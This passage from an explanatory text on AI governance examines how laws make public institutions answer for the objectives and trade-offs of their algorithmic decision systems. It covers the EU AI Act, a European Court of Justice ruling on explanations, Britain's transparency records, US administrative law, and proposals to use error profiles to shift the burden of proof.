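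CMS and the firms both set objectives here. A firm is responsible for its cut-offs and for how it treats its clinicians, and training its model only on Medicare's rules does not excuse a pattern of wrongful refusals. CMS chose to tie payment to averted spending and decides how closely to audit the results. It can rewrite the contract to change what the systems are in effect rewarded for, without access to any firm's code.

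## Laws and procedures that make an institution answer for its objective

The question Justin Fox asked ChatGPT about humanities grants became public only through a lawsuit. Several laws and official standards now require institutions to record at least part of their systems' purpose before any lawsuit. They differ in which choices institutions must record and who may read the records.

### The EU AI Act

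The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), places its most detailed duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help public authorities decide whether someone qualifies for essential benefits and services, or whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. *Recital 58*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives health care, social security and housing assistance as examples, and describes applicants as typically dependent on such help and vulnerable in relation to the authority. A European city that ran the home-repair fund with a learned model would probably have to comply with these duties. An agency that copied the review of humanities grants probably would not, because a research grant is hardly an essential benefit. The Act also does not cover formulas that people write entirely by hand, however much depends on their weights.

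The Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, who develops it or has it developed and supplies it under their own name, from its *deployer*, who uses it. A city that builds and uses its own model is both. An agency that uses a general-purpose chatbot to judge benefit claims can also become a provider.

The provider has to write a technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must state what the system is "designed to optimise for", explain the key design choices and the assumptions behind them, report accuracy for particular groups, and describe why the performance measures are appropriate. Under these rules, the vendor of the American cost score would have had to write that its software predicted next year's spending and explain why accuracy about spending was a good test of a product meant to find sick patients. Trying to explain this might have led someone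 at the company to notice the problem.

Annex IV is weaker on trade-offs. The provider must record them only where they concern technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. For example, a provider would have to record that it gave up some accuracy to make a model easier to oversee. If it treated one missed case as being as bad as ten false alarms, it could argue that this was a policy choice and not a technical solution, though the argument is fairly weak because a ratio built into training is part of what the system optimises for. But the repair fund's weight w could easily be left out of the file, because the city can set it after the provider has finished writing.

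The provider keeps the file for the authorities and does not have to publish it. Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system must separately assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body sends the results to a national authority, and a summary goes into an EU database. A committee with a scheme like the UK's liver score would have had to identify younger patients as likely to lose out, but not to explain why it counted five years instead of ten, because the assessment takes the system's intended purpose as given.

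The rules on human oversight have a similar limit. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limitations, disregard its output and stop it, and the deployer must give them training and authority. But even well-trained call screeners using a system like Allegheny County's would have no power to change what it predicts.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

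A system already on the market when the Act's requirements start to apply to it can stay in use without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives providers a reason to leave a bad target in place, because a provider that replaces it may have to meet every requirement. The Act as adopted in 2024 limits this problem for public authorities, whose older systems must comply by August 2030.

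The July regulation allows deployers, under strict safeguards, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. It does not require them to look for bias, but an agency that has never checked whom its system wrongly flags will find it harder to blame privacy law.

### An explanation for the person refused

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor risk. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every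 step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That suggestion helps someone whose data are wrong, but it can leave out whoever set the objective. Suppose the city from the earlier example sets w at 0.5, so that home A loses to home B by 0.60 to 0.65. The city could truthfully tell the household in home A that a need score above 0.4, instead of 0.3, would have got them the repair, without mentioning that setting w at 0.6 would also have done so. The weight is not the household's personal data, but it is arguably one of the principles that the city applied, and a national court could read the ruling that way.

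Most public bodies would dispute that the ruling applies to them because, as Busuioc points out, algorithms in the public sector usually inform an official's decision rather than make it alone. The Court had already held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. That reasoning might also cover a default that supervisors rarely override. The AI Act goes further by letting people ask what role a high-risk system played even when an official made the decision. Busuioc argues that an account of such a decision has to cover both how the algorithm reached its result and what the official did with it.

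### Britain's public records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that government bodies fill in and publish. It has fields for the senior official responsible for a tool, any outside supplier, the reason for using the tool, the alternatives considered, the data, the tool's performance and its role in decisions. Of the schemes described here, it comes closest to identifying a person responsible for a system. But a department can complete the template without stating a cost ratio or explaining why it chose one target over another.

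In 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments through policy, not statute. Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 records by that January. The number has since grown, but without a complete list of the tools in use, nobody outside government can tell how many records are missing. Published records can also be wrong, as Amsterdam's outdated register entry for Smart Check shows.

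### Reasons in American administrative law

When an American federal agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons. A court can strike the rule down if the reasons are inadequate. An agency that adopts a learned model in effect adopts thousands of small rules that nobody wrote, and it is not obvious what reasons it could give for them.

Strandburg argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that concern about such tools has focused too much on the person refused. Large decision systems divide the work. *Agenda setters*, such as a legislature acting for the public, decide what a scheme is for, *rulemakers* turn those aims into criteria, and *adjudicators* apply the criteria to cases. Each group needs explanations from the others. In the repair fund, the council needs to know whether the manager's criteria match its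 goal, and the housing officer can notice a home the criteria don't fit only if they know what the criteria were meant to achieve.

An unreadable model interferes with all of these exchanges, but Strandburg thinks agencies can still achieve much of what reasons are for by explaining the many things about a tool that people can explain, including its design and use. An inscrutable model still makes it harder for data scientists and subject specialists to work together, and harder to judge how the model will handle unusual cases or new circumstances. For example, if a written rule puts families with small children first because damp harms young lungs, an officer can see that this reason doesn't apply to an empty house, but an inscrutable model gives the officer no such reason to check.

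Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic in "Regulating by Robot" (2017) and later work. They argue that an agency can satisfy American law by stating the objective, showing that it serves the purpose Congress set, and demonstrating through tests that the system achieves it. Courts have long deferred to agencies on technical questions and not required them to explain every calculation. Coglianese and Lehr also think a precisely stated objective makes it easier to show that the machine is carrying out a human instruction and has no discretion of its own.

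Both positions rely on disclosure of the objective and the tests, but they differ over rare cases. A model can do well on average and still mark a contract for maintaining patient lifts as dispensable, and a report on its average performance would not reveal the error. Coglianese and Lehr's argument also depends on what the agency tests the model against. The American cost score would have passed a test of how well it predicted spending. An agency could therefore use their approach to defend a bad proxy unless the court asked for evidence about the goal itself.

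Both arguments help most when an agency announces a system and gives reasons for it, but an agency that buys a tool or an official who types a prompt may never publish a proposal. The White House budget office set rules for these situations in an April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. When a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or access to services, the agency must test the system in advance, assess its purpose and likely impact in writing, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

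An agency that says its staff considered many other things, as the Department of Veterans Affairs says of its contract reviews, could argue that a flag was only one input and not the "principal basis" for a decision. The memorandum is also an internal directive, so a refused applicant generally cannot enforce it in court. It does not bind states or counties, which run many of the systems that affect people most, including Allegheny County's.

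### Agencies as agents

A *principal-agent problem* arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has their own interests and knows things the other can't check. A car owner has this problem with a mechanic when they can't tell whether the brakes needed replacing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) applies the idea to automated decisions, with the public as the principal and the agency as its agent. People can see who got a benefit and who didn't, but not the design choices behind those results or how hard anyone tried to get them right.

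An agency in this position can put too little work into its system without anyone noticing, or work hard on preventing the wrong errors. When a court releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible and somebody is blamed, whereas few people hear about a person who was locked up needlessly. Officials therefore have a reason to prevent the first error even when doing so causes too many of the second. These incentives remain under automation, because the discretion moves to the people who design or buy the system. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of Amazon, which built software to screen job applications partly in the hope of avoiding bias. The company trained the software on past hiring decisions that had favoured men, and the software disadvantaged women.

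The second part of the problem is that the agency usually decides how much to disclose, and it bears the embarrassment and legal risk of disclosure while most of the benefit goes to others. Without alleging dishonesty, Cofone and Strandburg argue that officials have a predictable reason to overstate the dangers of openness, and that courts and legislators should not accept their claims without scrutiny.

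This account fits the firms that review Medicare treatments, because they earn money from refusals. It fits the UK's liver committee less obviously, because nobody gained from the five-year limit. But the account covers low effort as well as self-interest, and a committee that uses five years because the records are convenient may have done less work than patients would have wanted.

The account is less helpful when the public has no single view. Cofone and Strandburg measure a system against the decisions that would be right "from a social perspective", and leave it to experts and politics to determine which decisions those are. Disclosure can show that a city departed from its announced weight, but not whether the public would prefer to favour need or benefit. In the case of the humanities grants, the president and Congress wanted opposite things.

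### Who has to prove what

Someone who challenges a decision normally has to prove that something was wrong with it, but the agency holds the evidence about the model. Hilbert admits that this is one of the practical gaps in his account. Cofone and Strandburg propose shifting part of the burden of proof.

One proposal would first have every institution that makes important decisions with opaque machine-learning systems publish how outcomes differ between groups, along with an *error profile*, which gives the rate of each kind of mistake for the whole population and for each significant group. If the figures looked suspicious, a court or regulator would presume that the design serves the institution's interests and not the public's. The institution could rebut this presumption with a good explanation. If it couldn't, it would have to disclose more, in stages, until someone could see what went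 wrong.

Frequent mistakes of both kinds, false positives and false negatives, would call for an explanation, though a rough method is sometimes good enough, as when a lottery saves the cost of comparing everyone. An imbalance between the two that nobody can justify would also call for an explanation. Cofone and Strandburg think it almost certainly does more harm to refuse food stamps to a family that needs them than to give them to one that doesn't. A food-stamp office can therefore defend making more mistaken payments than mistaken refusals, but it would have to explain the opposite pattern.

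Differences between groups are the strongest sign of a problem, and a single error rate can hide them. Suppose a benefits office assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 40 | 110 |
| Wrongly approved | 110 | 40 |
| All errors | 150 | 150 |

People in group 2 are almost three times as likely to lose money they should have had, but the office could report a fair-sounding error rate of 15 per cent for each group. Cofone and Strandburg find this pattern in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

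Cofone and Strandburg would count it against an institution if it didn't know its error rates, and they think regulators might well ban a system for which nobody can supply an error profile. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because a hospital or welfare office would no longer benefit from not knowing its error rates and would have a reason to check its results before anyone else did.

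European equality law has used a similar rule for decades. In 1989 the European Court of Justice ruled on a case about Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer whose pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned what they did. The Court held that a woman did not have to work out how the system functioned. If she showed that women's average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate.

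The proposal would have worked well for the UK's liver scheme. The five-year limit might not have appeared in an error profile, but younger adults' longer waits would have been enough to require a justification. NHS Blood and Transplant would then have had to defend the limit, which is what Sarah Meredith and the patient group in 2015 wanted.

A presumption based on error profiles might have missed the fault in the American cost score. The share of Black patients among those the score selected looked favourable to them. Ideally the vendor would have measured errors against patients' health, but Cofone and Strandburg accept that an institution may have to estimate its error profile from its training or test data. The vendor's data recorded the target as spending, and the software looked fair when its errors were measured against spending. The presumption therefore needs a rule about who chooses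 the measure for judging errors, and it should not be the people who chose the target.

When numbers are small, gaps between groups can also arise by chance. If an agency with a perfectly even-handed system makes 20 independent comparisons between groups, and treats as suspicious any gap that chance would produce one time in 20, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). An agency that had to defend every such gap would waste much effort and might stop making comparisons. The Danfoss ruling's requirement of a relatively large number of employees is a sensible safeguard, but an agency should not be able to avoid explaining gaps by keeping its samples small. If it has too little data to judge a gap, the law could reasonably require it to say how it will collect more.

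A court that orders more disclosure because an office could not explain a gap has found only that the office failed to answer for its system, and that finding should not settle who is to blame.

### Gaming, trade secrets and privacy

Agencies often say that people will cheat if they know how a system works. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (De Laat, 2017) explains why this worry is greater for predictions than for ratings. If a hotel learns that guests rate its cleanliness, it can clean its rooms, and everyone benefits. But a loan applicant's card history only predicts whether they will repay, so the applicant might improve the history without becoming more likely to repay.

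Cofone and Strandburg reply that gaming is a serious threat only if the measure is loosely connected to what matters, people can change how they score on it, doing so takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, and the change does not make them truly more eligible. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. Anybody could meet a requirement of ten hours of volunteering in a couple of days. Hardly anyone would volunteer ten hours a week for five years without that devotion, so the longer requirement is both a better measure and safer to publish.

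These conditions give agencies some reason to keep certain inputs secret, but hardly any reason to hide an objective, because applicants cannot change what the designers chose to predict. A welfare claimant who knew that Smart Check counted the addresses on file might remove one, but knowing that it predicted which applications were worth investigating would not have helped anyone cheat. This argument is weaker for institutions that supply the data. A hospital that knows how many points each symptom earns has an incentive to describe its patients in ways that score higher, so if the weights are published, some records need to be checked.

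The main justification for trade secrecy is that companies will invest more in new products if rivals cannot copy them at once. This gives an agency no reason to hide a system it built itself with public money, and an agency that commissions a system can pay for openness in the contract. The case is harder when a company sells the same product to many customers, as with the cost score. Even there, a rival would have learned very little from being told that the score predicted spending, since the leading products all did much the same. According to Cofone and Strandburg, New York City's education department has used trade secrecy to avoid telling parents how its school admissions lottery works, which suggests that officials invoke it readily.

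De Laat adds that publishing training data can reveal private information about people, and concludes that only oversight bodies should see everything. He is probably right about the data and some models, but an agency can still tell the public its objective, trade-off weights and error rates. Similarly, under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

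Oversight bodies have their own interests. An auditor who depends on an agency for future work may be reluctant to criticise it, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Expertise is also a problem, because a reviewer needs to understand both the statistics and the service. The reviewers who approved Amsterdam's project before its pilot did not prevent the faults in its design.

### When paperwork has consequences

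An agency can fill in every form without changing what it does. Busuioc divides accountability into three stages: an institution gives information, explains and justifies what it did, and may then face consequences. Most of the rules described here are strongest at the first stage. The AI Act provides for large fines but lets each member state decide to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A British department that publishes a poor record, or none, mainly faces criticism.

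The stages can also become separated. The UK liver committee received a clear warning in 2015 and had the power to act on it, but apparently had no duty to answer it. Amsterdam's Participation Council could ask questions and give advice but not stop the project. The judge in the humanities case could impose consequences, but did so more than a year after people had lost their funding.

Documenting a choice can be worthwhile even when no penalty is in prospect, because people may notice a bad choice when they have to defend it. This is more likely if the person who signs the document has the authority to change the system, and less likely if a contractor completes it after the software has arrived. Setting a date to reconsider the choice also helps. The emergency change to the American lung allocation weights has an expiry date, so the Board has to act if it wants to keep the new weights.
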